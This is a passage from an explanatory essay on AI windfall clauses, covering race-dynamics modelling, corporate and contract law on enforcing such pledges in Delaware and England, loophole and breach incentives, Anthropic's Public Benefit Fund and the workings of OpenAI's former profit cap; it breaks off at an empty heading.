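or full safety if Δ is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and there is a 60% chance of disaster.

With a windfall clause, the winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize. Companies value the donation less than profits, and Bova and colleagues call this shortfall "donation enmity", or d. A company with a d of 0 values donating the money as much as keeping it, while one with a d of 1 thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. The winner's prize becomes 1 − τd. A loser gets (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d), because it also cares about the causes that receive the money. The clause narrows the gap between winning and losing, so the runner-up has less reason to cut corners and the leader can be more careful.

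If d is 0.2 in the example above and the companies pledge half the prize, the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 and the runner-up's from 0.20 to 0.47. A pledge of about 65% removes the risk. The leader gives away most of its prize but is still better off, because it is far more likely to get one.

Companies sign if they expect to do better with the clause than without it. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no company can stay out and profit from its rivals' restraint.

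Bova and colleagues first consider companies that must decide before anyone knows who is ahead. In a race they regard as typical, with two companies and enmity of 0.5, both would pledge the entire prize if donation enmity is at most about 0.4. Without the clause, that race has a 23% chance of disaster. With five companies, the chance rises to 45%, and by the same equations the companies would accept donation enmity of up to about 0.67, so they would sign even if they disliked the donation more than a rival's victory. Companies are also more willing to sign when they are closer in capability or mind losing more. Bova and colleagues warn policymakers not to make a race more dangerous on purpose to get signatures.

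They also find that it is often easier to agree on a clause once everyone's capability is known, and they conclude that companies which signed early will rarely want to leave. But that conclusion averages over large and small leads. A leader that is far ahead can be safe without the clause, so the clause is only a cost to it. In the two-company race, if both have pledged everything and donation enmity is 0.2, the leader would be better off without the clause 64% of the time. With five companies, the figure is 33%. If such a leader left, safety would suffer little, because it can afford to be careful anyway. But its departure would seriously undermine the sharing of the money, since the company most likely to earn the windfall would no longer be bound to share it.

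The effect also depends on the size of the pledge, and a pledge small enough for boards to accept would do little to slow the race. In the example with a 60% chance of disaster, pledging 10% of profits, the share the illustrative windfall function takes when profits reach 2% of gross world product, lowers the chance only to 56%. Pledging 34%, the share due when profits reach 20% of gross world product, lowers it only to 44%.

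Bova and colleagues' results also hold only if every competitor signs and keeps its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that many important AI companies are in China, so the agreement would have to cover companies under rival governments. In the model, only one company wins, a disaster hurts all companies equally, and no company can earn a windfall without risking that disaster. The clause would do less to encourage caution if several companies could share the market, or if a company expected others to suffer most of the harm.

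### Would chief executives race harder?

Bova and colleagues assume that the winner and the losers feel the same way about the donation. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a forum post from early 2023, challenges this on the grounds that the winning company's chief executive might decide where the money goes. A hired chief executive normally has a personal claim to very little of a company's profits, and a founder might have 10%. The rest belongs to other shareholders, including pension funds and ordinary savers. If a clause takes half the profits and the chief executive chooses the recipients, a founder who runs the company and owns 10% of it has 5% of the profits to spend freely and another 50% to give away. The founder cannot spend the donated money on personal luxuries but can use it to advance political aims, which is what many extremely rich people want money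 for.

A windfall clause may make rival chief executives race harder, because losing to a company that has signed one may alarm them more than an ordinary defeat. They probably own some of the winner's shares through their investments, and the clause would reduce what they gain from its success. It would also leave someone whose politics they may detest with trillions of dollars to give away.

The objection also holds within the model. If the winner values its donations as highly as its profits, a clause makes the race more dangerous whenever the losers would rather the winner keep the money than give it away.

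The objection has less force under the illustrative windfall function. If profits equaled 2% of gross world product, a founder who owned a tenth of the company would have 9% of the profits to spend freely instead of 10%, and would decide how to give away another 10%, which would still be a fortune every year.

One commenter replied that all the distribution schemes sketched by O'Keefe and colleagues pay into a trust that the company does not control. The post's author answered that, in practice, companies would probably give managers great discretion over the makeup of the trust. A second commenter suggested board oversight, but the author thought it would prevent only gross abuses, since many technology companies have weak boards. Shareholders could direct the money in proportion to their holdings, which would reduce the incentive to race. But those who already give to charity could then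 give less of their own money. A third commenter doubted that shareholder control is as broadly based as the post suggests, because index funds hold many of the votes and may not represent ordinary savers.

As a remedy, the post proposes that all companies name the same beneficiaries in advance, for instance by committing to equal cash payments to everyone. The winner and losers would then view the donation in much the same way, as Bova and colleagues assume. Chief executives may be less willing to accept this. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest winning companies' support by giving them some influence over how the money is spent, but that influence could also make rivals race harder.

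### Has anyone signed?

No AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause as of December 2026. In 2023, *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* reported no known case of an AI company backing such a promise with a legally binding trust. A company could have signed in secret, but it would have given up the goodwill that is one of the main reasons to sign.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is the closest current arrangement to a windfall clause. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may add 2% of the company to the initial 5% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. Canelakes puts the initial stake at about $74 billion at the closing price on 23 November. If the baseline is the offering price of $83, as TechCrunch reported, the board could first add shares when the share price reaches about $124.50.

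Like a windfall clause, the fund can take a larger share as the company becomes more successful. How much larger depends on whether "every 50%" means 50% above the previous step or 50% of the baseline. If Anthropic's value rose tenfold and the board added shares at every opportunity, the fund would have 15% of the company under the first reading and 41% under the second.

However, the board does not have to add anything, and the steps depend on Anthropic's own value instead of its profits as a share of GWP. The fund is also a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so there is no independent distributor to sue if the money does not arrive. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had decided who would choose the beneficiaries of their wealth-sharing plans. Anthropic has since said it will publish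 more about the fund's governance in the coming months.

Arrangements like this may help explain why no company seems to have signed a windfall clause. Anthropic can hope for much of the goodwill that O'Keefe and colleagues describe while its board keeps control of the money and any increase. Signing would require it to give up that control, and it would gain mainly a more believable promise and perhaps some protection from governments.

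## Could a court make a company keep its promise?

A windfall clause is more believable than a board's good intentions only if someone can enforce it. A company that signs early can probably show that it was legally allowed to sign, and a distributor can probably show that the promise is binding. It is much harder to get a court to order a remedy that costs the company as much as keeping the promise would.

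### May directors sign?

More major American companies are incorporated in Delaware than in any other state, so Delaware law governs what most of their directors may do. It lets a company give money to charity, but the directors must do so in the company's interest. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that their decision was good for the company. A shareholder who objects to a gift has to overcome this presumption, and the directors can point to a benefit as vague as goodwill.

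Gifts must also be reasonable in size. The main case, *Sullivan v. Hammer*, concerned Armand Hammer, head of the oil company Occidental Petroleum, who wanted a museum for his paintings. Occidental's board planned to spend about $50 million on construction and $35.6 million on an annuity to help run the museum, together 15% of the company's pre-tax earnings for 1988. Shareholders sued, then settled on terms that let the museum go ahead. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the settlement in *Kahn v. Sullivan* (Justice Holland, 1991). It agreed with the lower court that the test for a gift is reasonableness, and that the tax code's rules on corporate donations are a "helpful guide".

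O'Keefe and colleagues found no modern case in which an American court had struck down a company's charitable gift. But the Hammer case is weaker support than it looks, because the judges decided only that the settlement was fair, given that the shareholders would probably have lost at trial. The lower court called the settlement "meager".

A large windfall payment would also exceed the 10% of taxable income that the tax code lets a company deduct. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the company signs. They compare it to stock options, which let employees buy shares later at a price fixed in advance. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, when investors valued the whole company at $100 million. He used them in 2012 and 2013 and made more than $5.3 billion before tax. That would be absurd pay for running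 a $100 million company, but nobody knew in 2005 how much the options would be worth.

The comparison is right about timing, but it does not show that the expected cost is small. If signing would cost a leading developer $200 billion, its directors would need good evidence that goodwill and protection from governments were worth that much. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that signing could breach directors' duties if windfall profits were imminent, so directors have the most legal freedom to sign when the company seems least likely to have to pay.

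A developer that makes losses has no taxable income, so the 10% guide does not help its directors justify a gift. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Their directors can defend a gift as serving that purpose, a defense that Occidental's directors did not have.

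Shareholders who object to the promise usually have three years to sue the directors for breach of duty in Delaware courts, starting when the directors sign it. In Kahn v. Seaboard, shareholders challenged a ten-year contract for seven ships about four years after the company made it. They argued that each payment was a new wrong, but the court held that the payments were just what the company owed under the contract. A shareholder who waited for a windfall before suing would probably be too late.

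Even a shareholder who could prove a breach of duty might fail to stop the payments, because courts are reluctant to take contract rights away from an innocent third party. When shareholders of the energy company El Paso challenged its sale, the judge thought they would probably prove wrongdoing, but he refused to rewrite the deal because the buyer had never agreed to the terms the shareholders wanted. A distributor could expect similar protection if it was independent of the directors who signed the contract.

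A lawsuit to enforce a promise can also fail because it was filed too late. In May 2026 a jury rejected Elon Musk's claim that OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, because he had sued after a three-year limit, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The jury did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. A distributor that learned too late that a signatory had moved its technology elsewhere could lose for the same reason.

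### When a promise becomes an obligation

Courts do not usually enforce promises to make gifts, because in a contract each side has to give something. Lawyers call this consideration. The simplest solution is for the distributor to promise something in return, such as publicising the company's donations or setting up charitable programmes.

If the distributor gives nothing in return, an American court may still enforce the promise as a charitable pledge. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, treats such pledges as binding without proof that the charity relied on them. In one of its examples, a donor promises a university $100,000 in five instalments and dies after paying two, and the estate has to pay the rest. California and New York are stricter and require that the charity or someone else acted on the promise. O'Keefe and colleagues think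 setting up a distributor or persuading other companies to sign would be enough.

John Bridge, a law student at the time, examined the clause under English law in *England & Wales & Windfalls*. He found that directors could lawfully sign, and that the promise would bind the company if the distributor gave something in return or if the company made it in a deed, a formal signed document. He was more worried about competition law. If many developers signed and urged their rivals to follow, the regulator might treat this as an understanding to compete less hard, because signatories would have less money to spend on research. The clauses would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover.

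Bridge considers this unlikely and suggests asking the regulator for its opinion beforehand. He also advises companies not to publicise the clause loudly, but they would then lose much of the goodwill that might motivate them to sign. The clause that Bova and colleagues model, which takes effect only if every competitor signs, seems especially open to this challenge.

### Ways out

A signatory might report its windfall profits in an affiliate, another company under the same ownership that never signed. To prevent this, O'Keefe and colleagues would make the clause cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, and add up their profits before applying the brackets. American companies have put off taxes by keeping profits abroad, but a windfall clause can count profits wherever a company earns them. The contract should also require any new parent company to sign, since shareholders could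 otherwise create one and move the business into it.

The company might instead pay out everything to its shareholders before the distributor can collect. Dividends do not reduce profits, so the company would owe the same amount but have less money to pay it. American companies can lawfully pay dividends only from what remains after their liabilities, including anything they owe the distributor. Bridge sees no problem with dividends under English law either. But as O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge, this protection disappears if the promise is not legally binding.

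Selling the technology to a company that has not signed is more serious, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the shareholders would gain nothing from such a sale. Suppose the technology is worth $9 trillion and the clause would send two-thirds of that to the distributor, leaving the shareholders $3 trillion. If the company sells the technology for $6 trillion, the price counts as profit, so two-thirds goes to the distributor and the shareholders get only $2 trillion. The shareholders get $3 trillion only if the buyer pays the full $9 trillion, and the distributor then still gets $6 trillion.

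Under the illustrative brackets, selling is even less attractive. Suppose the technology would earn 2% of GWP, or $2.56 trillion, every year from now on. The company would give away about 10% of that. At a discount rate of 10%, these profits are worth $25.6 trillion today. If a buyer paid that sum at once, the company's profits for the year would reach 20% of GWP, and it would owe 34% of them. The shareholders would keep $16.9 trillion from the sale, compared with $22.9 trillion if they kept the technology.

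This reasoning fails when the sale happens early, before most people see what the technology is worth. Bridge describes a large shareholder who privately believes that one division will soon produce a windfall. Suppose outsiders value that division at $95 billion. A company worth $5 billion, which has not signed, buys it with new shares, and the seller passes those shares to its own shareholders, who then own 95% of the buyer. If the seller has no other profits, it owes nothing, because $95 billion is below 0.1% of GWP.

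If the division later earns $3.7 trillion a year, the original shareholders own 95% of those profits. If they had kept the division in the signatory, the clause would have sent 13% to the distributor and left them about 87%. The trick works whenever their stake in the buyer is bigger than the share of profits they could have kept under the clause. If the buyer had been as large as the division, they would have owned only half of it and would have done better by keeping the promise.

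O'Keefe and colleagues expect some help from the duty of good faith, which American law reads into contracts, but a recent Delaware case suggests it would help less than they hoped. In 2019 Johnson & Johnson agreed to buy Auris Health, which made surgical robots, for $3.4 billion plus up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached ten milestones. Johnson & Johnson then pitted one of the robots against its own rival product, merged the two projects and eventually shelved the robot. The Auris products missed every milestone, and Auris's former shareholders received none of the extra money.

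The former shareholders sued, and in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026) the Delaware Supreme Court upheld most of the damages they had won. The contract expressly required Johnson & Johnson to put as much effort into the robots as it usually put into similar priority products. Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented the shareholders, puts the final judgment at about $811 million.

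But the court refused to use the implied duty of good faith to rescue the first milestone for the shelved robot. The contract had tied that milestone to one kind of regulatory approval, and the regulator later required another. Holmes, Halper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Supreme Court’s Earnout Decision Reinforces Primacy of Contract* that the court reserves this duty for gaps the parties did not anticipate and cases where one side abuses its discretion. The sellers could have foreseen a change of regulatory route and bargained for it. An escape route that O'Keefe and colleagues described in print in 2020 is also foreseeable, so a Delaware court would probably expect the contract to deal with it.

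English judges are even more hostile to duties of good faith, including those the parties write into the contract. Bridge therefore recommends stating the purpose of the clause at the start, combining a general duty of good faith with specific ones, and adding outright prohibitions. For example, the contract could require the company to give the distributor a day's notice before exchanging rights in its technology for shares. With that notice, the distributor could have asked a court to block the $95 billion sale.

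### What a court could order

If a company earns a windfall and does not pay, the distributor has a straightforward claim for money. Bridge is more concerned about breaches that happen before the windfall, such as that early sale. English courts award damages to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept the contract. When this depends on events that have not happened, the judge estimates the chances. But a judge disregards any chance that is only "remote speculation", and the loss must also have seemed reasonably likely when the parties signed.

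The award would therefore depend heavily on how likely the judge thought a windfall was. Payments of $488 billion a year, starting now and continuing forever, are worth about $5.4 trillion at a 10% discount rate. A judge who thought there was a 30% chance of a windfall would value the loss at $1.6 trillion, and one who put the chance at 1% would value it at $54 billion. A judge who found the idea fanciful would award nothing. The distributor would have to prove its case largely from evidence that the company holds.

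Judges may be more receptive now that investors have valued an AI developer at well over a trillion dollars. In the Johnson & Johnson case, Delaware's courts also awarded damages for payments that had never come due. But sales of surgical robots are much easier to forecast than profits on a scale no company has ever earned.

Because a court must look back to the date of signing, the drafters also face a trade-off. The more improbable a windfall looked then, the easier it is for directors to justify the promise, but the harder it is for the distributor to claim that its loss was reasonably likely.

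A distributor would often prefer specific performance, a court order to do what the contract promised. English judges can refuse it, and usually do when damages would be adequate. They may well find damages adequate here, since a windfall clause is a promise to pay money. They also refuse specific performance to someone who gave nothing in return for the promise, even if the company made the promise in a deed. They will not undo a sale to a buyer who paid for the technology in good faith, although they would disregard a sham company set up to evade the clause.

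The contract could try to settle the question of damages by stating that both parties agree a windfall is not remote speculation, so that the company could not argue otherwise in court. But English courts strike out a term as a penalty if it punishes a breach out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest in the contract being kept. A sceptical judge could easily take that view of a term that costs the company billions of pounds for breaking a promise that might never have paid anything. The distributor would then have to rely on ordinary damages, which the same judge might put at zero.

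*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a mathematical model of how courts treat penalties in AI commitments, implies that drafters should ask for the largest penalty the law ever allows. Asking for less gains nothing in the model, because a court that sees no legitimate interest behind a penalty reduces it to compensation, however modest it was.

Bridge suggests several repairs, but each has limits:

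| Repair | What it would achieve | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Let a panel of experts set the damages | Keeps the estimate away from a sceptical judge | The company will want sceptics on the panel, and will know more than the panel does |
| Agree that a windfall is not remote speculation | Stops the company from arguing that the loss is too uncertain | A court may strike it out as a penalty |
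| Have the distributor give something in return | Makes specific performance possible | A judge may still think that damages are enough |
| Name specific performance as the main remedy | Encourages an undecided judge and may deter a breach | Judges do not let a contract dictate this choice |
| Promise a unique class of shares instead of cash | Makes it harder to argue that damages are enough | The company's own rules may block it, and the shares lose value if the technology leaves |

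Regular disclosure to the distributor would make a breach easier to prove, but a developer is unlikely to let outsiders inspect its most valuable work. Bridge also mentions giving the distributor part ownership of the technology, so that it could keep its rights if the technology were sold. The distributor would still have to show which system was going to produce the windfall. He concludes that a determined company with good lawyers could probably avoid keeping its promise, and he expects similar difficulties in other countries whose contract law is based on English law.

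### When breaking the promise pays

Efficient breach means breaking a contract because the expected penalty costs less than keeping it. Suppose a company owes a debt D. If it refuses to pay, there is a chance q that a court will make it pay in full. Refusing also costs it L in legal fees and damage to its reputation, whether it wins or loses. Paying costs D, while refusing costs qD + L on average, so breach pays when

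L < (1 − q) × D

If D is $488 billion and q is 90%, the company gains by refusing as long as L is less than about $49 billion.

Legal fees are unlikely to come close to that, but damage to the company's reputation could. A company that owes this much every year would be worth around $40 trillion before tax at a 10% discount rate, so a loss of $49 billion is only about 0.12% of its value. If the company refused to make any payment ever again, it would gain unless the damage reached about $540 billion, or only 1.3% of its value. Customers, employees and governments could easily do that much harm if they cared enough and had alternatives. But customers may not be able to do without a company that earns this much.

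A surcharge could remove the incentive to refuse. Suppose a company that loses in court must pay m times the debt, and q is the chance that a court enforces the promise. Refusing then saves the company nothing on average if m is at least 1 ÷ q. A surcharge of about 11% is enough when q is 90%, but it has to be 100% when q is 50%. The less reliable the courts are, the larger the surcharge has to be, and the more it looks like a penalty that a judge should strike out.

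The formula also uses a fixed chance that the company will be made to pay, but a company with trillions of dollars at stake can spend heavily to lower that chance.

### A trillion-dollar search for loopholes

Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in 2020. He imagined a signatory that earns $11 trillion in a year and would rationally spend up to $10 trillion to escape its obligations for that year alone. The drafters must write the contract long before then, when nobody knows whether it will ever matter. Even if they had $10 million, which Leike considered an extravagant budget, the contract would have to withstand a search for loopholes costing up to a million times as much.

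He knew of no legal battle nearly as unequal. When American states sued the tobacco industry, the companies ended up owing $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees exceeded $8 billion. The states would have outspent the companies a million to one only if the companies had spent about $8,000.

In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's sued two activists, a part-time bar worker and an unemployed postal worker, over leaflets that accused it of destroying rainforests and mistreating animals, among other things. The courts denied the activists legal aid. They spent about £30,000 over ten years, while McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars, and even that is less than a thousand times as much. The activists lost, although the judge accepted some of their claims. The European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the imbalance had denied them a fair trial.

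Leike's figures overstate the imbalance for the clause that O'Keefe and colleagues sketched. Its illustrative brackets require a payment of about $2 trillion on profits of $11 trillion. A company could sensibly spend no more than that to avoid paying, but that is still 200,000 times the drafting budget.

One reply is that legal spending has diminishing returns. Once a company has hired the best lawyers and examined all the evidence, another billion dollars will do little to change a judge's mind. This is persuasive about arguments in court, but less so about ways to stay out of court, because a company can also spend money on restructuring itself or lobbying for new laws. Leike points to the large technology companies' success in avoiding tax.

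Billions of individual beneficiaries would struggle to organise a lawsuit, but a single distributor could defend the clause for all of them. It could also be well funded. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making the signatory pay the distributor's legal fees, and the distributor would have income from earlier payments. If a company's profits had grown gradually to 1% of GWP, the company would be paying $11.5 billion a year, more than the states' lawyers earned from all the tobacco litigation. The distributor could save part of this for a later dispute, but it would have no such fund if the company broke its promise before any payment was due.

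Leike's critique also helped inspire O'Keefe's later work on AI systems that obey the law. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents able to do computer-based work as well as human experts should be designed to obey human laws. Under the definition in an earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, such a system obeys the law even if the person it works for would rather it did not. The framework would give AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, an idea that Hernandez Delgado (2025) examines in *The Law-Following AI Framework*.

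A company that depended on agents like these would find it harder to forge accounts, bribe officials or hide assets from the distributor. But breaking a contract is not usually a crime, and looking for loopholes is legal. A law-following agent could still find the early sale to a small buyer, or advise the company that paying damages would be cheaper. The signatory might also design the agents, and it would have little reason to make them stricter than the law requires.

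### When the company is stronger than the courts

These remedies all assume that the company obeys a court when it loses, but O'Keefe and colleagues accept that it might not. Any company with large obligations under the clause would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and it might bribe or threaten judges, witnesses and lawmakers. If it did, q in the formula for efficient breach would fall towards zero, and the company would gain by refusing to pay whenever the other costs were smaller than the debt.

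Proposed safeguards include choosing courts with a wide reach and a strong record of enforcement, and giving the distributor a stake in the company. Using courts in several countries would probably help most, because a company that earns money around the world has property that many governments can seize. A stake in the company would spare the distributor from suing for each payment, but a company that can defy the courts can also refuse to recognise a shareholder. Another proposal is to give the distributor access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit. This also depends on the company's cooperation, because it would have to hand over the system most likely to help the distributor win.

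A company may be able to escape its promise legally by getting the law changed. Its home government could limit payments to foreign charities or tax the windfall before the distributor receives any of it. Voters might well support this, because a distributor that served the whole world would spend most of the money abroad. An honest court would have to apply the new law, even if the company had lobbied for it.

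## How did OpenAI's profit cap work?

Under OpenAI's profit cap, investors agreed when they bought in that any profits above a fixed sum would belong to a charity. They never had a claim to those profits, whereas a windfall clause creates a debt that a company may later try to escape.

### Why a charity wanted investors

OpenAI started in 2015 as a charity. It aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, and to make sure everyone benefited. In March 2019 it announced a new company, OpenAI LP, explaining that the charity would have to invest billions of dollars in computing, staff and supercomputers much sooner than it had planned (OpenAI, 2019).

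Donors were unlikely to provide that much. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, says in Stanford eCorner's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2023) that donors are harder to persuade because they never see any of their money again. An ordinary company could raise the money, but its shareholders would then own all its future profits. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not think one group of investors should have that. TheZvi's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* quotes him as saying that if OpenAI built AGI, it might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe", roughly everything of value that anyone could ever reach.

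### How the parts fitted together

The charity's board controlled OpenAI LP, which employed most of the staff. Investors and employees were entitled to the company's profits up to a cap, and the charity was entitled to any profits above it.

The company's main legal duty was to advance OpenAI's charter, a statement of its mission. Everyone who took a stake signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if it cost them some or all of their money. Only a minority of the charity's board could hold stakes. Those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including all decisions about payouts.

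Later paperwork kept these terms. Aestas, LLC's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement* (2023), which governed a holding company in OpenAI's structure, opens by warning that the company might never make a profit and could spend all its cash on research without owing its members anything. That freedom protected the mission from impatient investors, but it could also leave the charity with nothing, because the charity would receive the excess only if the company paid money out. A company that reinvested everything could postpone that payment indefinitely, just as it could under a windfall clause.

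### What the cap meant in dollars

OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected the multiples to fall as it made progress and the risk shrank.

Sutskever compared these stakes to bonds because they disappear once the company has paid them off. After the last payment, OpenAI would in effect be a charity again. He thought this might happen around the time AI was causing severe economic disruption, when the change would do the most good.

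Suppose a company raises money from three groups:

| Group | Money invested | Cap | Most it can receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investors | $100 million | 100 times | $10 billion |
| Middle investors | $1 billion | 20 times | $20 billion |
| Late investors | $10 billion | 6 times | $60 billion |

The charity receives nothing until the company has paid out $90 billion, and everything after that. If payouts total $100 billion, the charity receives $10 billion, and if they total $1 trillion, it receives $910 billion. The order in which the three groups are paid determines which investors lose if the money runs out, but it doesn't affect when the charity starts being paid.

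The early investors have by far the highest multiple but account for only a ninth of the $90 billion, while the late investors account for two-thirds. The amount owed to investors ahead of the charity depends on the multiple times the sum invested, so a company that keeps raising larger sums can increase that amount even while its caps fall. OpenAI raised $122 billion in a single round in March 2026, according to The Next Web. It had removed the caps by then, but a cap of only five times on that round would have put another $610 billion ahead of the charity.

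### Who was owed what

Much of what is known about investors' actual claims comes from exhibits and testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Next Web lists five early investors: Khosla Ventures and Reid Hoffman's foundation with $50 million each, the University of Michigan with $20 million, a Y Combinator fund with $10 million, and Paul Buchheit's trust with $3 million. One exhibit gave Michigan's stake a "target redemption" of $2 billion, 100 times its investment. On the same terms, the five could together have received $13.3 billion.

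Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, after the first round, but OpenAI declined to disclose the cap on Microsoft's return (Kahn, 2019, *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*). By early 2023 Microsoft had committed $13 billion in total. Its target return, which later emerged in court, was $92 billion, about seven times the investment (Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment*). Fortune (2023), which had seen an outline of the deal, put the total at $105 billion because it counted the return of the original $13 billion separately. Both figures are far below the first round's cap of 100 times the investment.

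Employees held what Sherwood News describes as "profit participation units" instead of ordinary shares or options, and OpenAI capped these too. Sutskever said that people who joined earlier had higher caps, and that all the founders except Altman held capped equity. Under the Aestas agreement, units normally vested over four years, and members needed the company's consent to sell them. Members who left lost all their units if they did not sign a release of legal claims within 60 days.

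The best evidence on the total comes from David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, reports his account of the 2023 terms. OpenAI had to make $275 billion to satisfy everyone's claims, and the charity would receive anything beyond that. The $275 billion included a claim by the charity itself, which could receive $6.08 billion for intellectual property valued at $60.8 million. This was the same 100-times multiple that first-round investors got, but the valuation was so low that the charity's claim made up only 2.2% of the total. Schizer was testifying for the side that said the charity had lost out, but his figures are consistent with one another and with Microsoft's target.

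Reports about the order of payment are less complete. The University of Michigan would be paid before Microsoft, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *University of Michigan’s $20M OpenAI Bet Is Now Worth $2 Billion* (2026). Mathews and Kahn (2023), in *Microsoft is weighing $10 billion investment in OpenAI, sources say*, cite a report by the news site Semafor that Microsoft would take 75% of profits until it had recovered its investment. The charity's right to the excess came last.

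OpenAI never published the employees' multiples or those of most later investors. The five early investors, Microsoft and the charity account for about $111 billion of the $275 billion, which leaves some $164 billion in claims with no public breakdown. It is also unclear where the charity's own $6.08 billion ranked in the order of payment. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to work out what a company owes under a windfall clause, but for most of the time OpenAI's cap existed, nobody outside the company and its investors could have said when the charity would start to be paid.

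### Caps that grew by a fifth each year

In 2023 The Information and The Economist reported a rule change that would let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025. Evidence at the trial supported these reports. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had sent its board a memo about the $92 billion target in January 2023, with a footnote recording a 20% annual increase from 2025. The technology site GeekWire reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, confirmed the figures in court. According to Luciano-Adams, the target would also rise with inflation, and the increases would continue until Microsoft had received the full amount. Schizer described the increases as applying to investors generally.

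Leaving inflation aside, a 100-fold cap becomes

100 × 1.2^n

after n years of increases. After ten years it is about 620-fold, and Michigan's maximum has gone from $2 billion to $12.4 billion. Microsoft's target would double in just under four years and reach $570 billion in ten.

There is a reasonable argument for some increase. A fixed sum is worth less the longer an investor waits for it, and OpenAI was free to make its investors wait for decades. But at 20% a year the cap behaves like a loan at 20% interest, and the charity gets the excess only after the company has cleared the whole loan. In the three-group example, suppose all unpaid claims rise by 20% each year, just before the company makes that year's payment:

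| Paid out each year | Charity's first dollar, fixed caps | Charity's first dollar, rising caps |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | Year 10 | Never |
| $20 billion | Year 5 | Year 13 |
| $50 billion | Year 2 | Year 3 |

At $10 billion a year, the company keeps falling further behind, because the claims grow by $18 billion in the first year alone. At $20 billion a year, it eventually catches up, but by then investors have collected $253 billion instead of $90 billion.

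The real claims were about three times as large. If the whole $275 billion grew at this rate, OpenAI would have to pay out more than $55 billion a year to stop the total from rising. At its pace in the third quarter of 2026, its revenue would be $40 billion a year, before any costs. After ten years without payments, the claims would reach $1.7 trillion, and holding them steady would take $340 billion a year. A very successful company could then pay its investors hundreds of billions of dollars every year and never owe the charity any of the excess.

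The charity would still receive a lot of money if OpenAI became rich enough. A company that paid out 2% of GWP, or $2.56 trillion, could cover even $1.7 trillion in a single year. The increases cost the charity most in futures where OpenAI does very well without coming to dominate the world economy. Investors in 2023 probably thought those futures much more likely.

### Was 100 times a real limit?

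TechCrunch reported in 2019 that some people thought the cap was a limit "in name only", and suggested that a cap of 10 or 20 times might have served many of the same goals. That July, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, wrote to colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". GeekWire found the email among the court filings.

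OpenAI answered that the multiple was "commensurate with the risks in front of us". It also told Kahn that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap, so most of the value would still go to humanity.

The first part of this answer is stronger than the critics acknowledged. Suppose an investor wants an average return of 20% a year, expects to wait ten years, and thinks the investment will pay either the full cap or nothing. The investor then needs to get back 6.2 times the original sum on average. With a cap of 100 times the investment, a 6.2% chance of success is enough. The required chance rises to 31% with a cap of 20 times and 62% with a cap of 10 times. Few people in 2019 would have thought OpenAI's chances were that high. Vinod Khosla, whose firm invested $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, has said he sent his own investors a letter of apology because the bet looked so foolhardy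 (Fortune, 2026).

The cap would also have limited the first investors' returns in practice. At a valuation of about $1 billion, Khosla's $50 million corresponded to about 5% of the company, and its return was capped at $5 billion. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026, so even if later rounds had shrunk Khosla's stake to 1%, it would have been worth $8.5 billion without a cap. OpenAI's claim that most of the value would go to humanity is harder to defend, because it depended on the later caps staying fixed and on AGI being as lucrative as OpenAI expected.

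Hood also saw that the cap covered only part of Microsoft's potential gains. She expected the main gains to come from Azure, the cloud business that supplied OpenAI's computing. Nadella told the court that Microsoft earned money from OpenAI through Azure payments, a share of profits and the return on its investment, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026). A cap on investment returns does not limit what an investor earns as a supplier. A windfall clause signed by OpenAI would not have limited those earnings either, because computing costs are deducted before profit is calculated. Under a separate limit in its early agreements, Microsoft had no rights to technology developed after OpenAI reached AGI.

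### How a cap differs from a windfall clause

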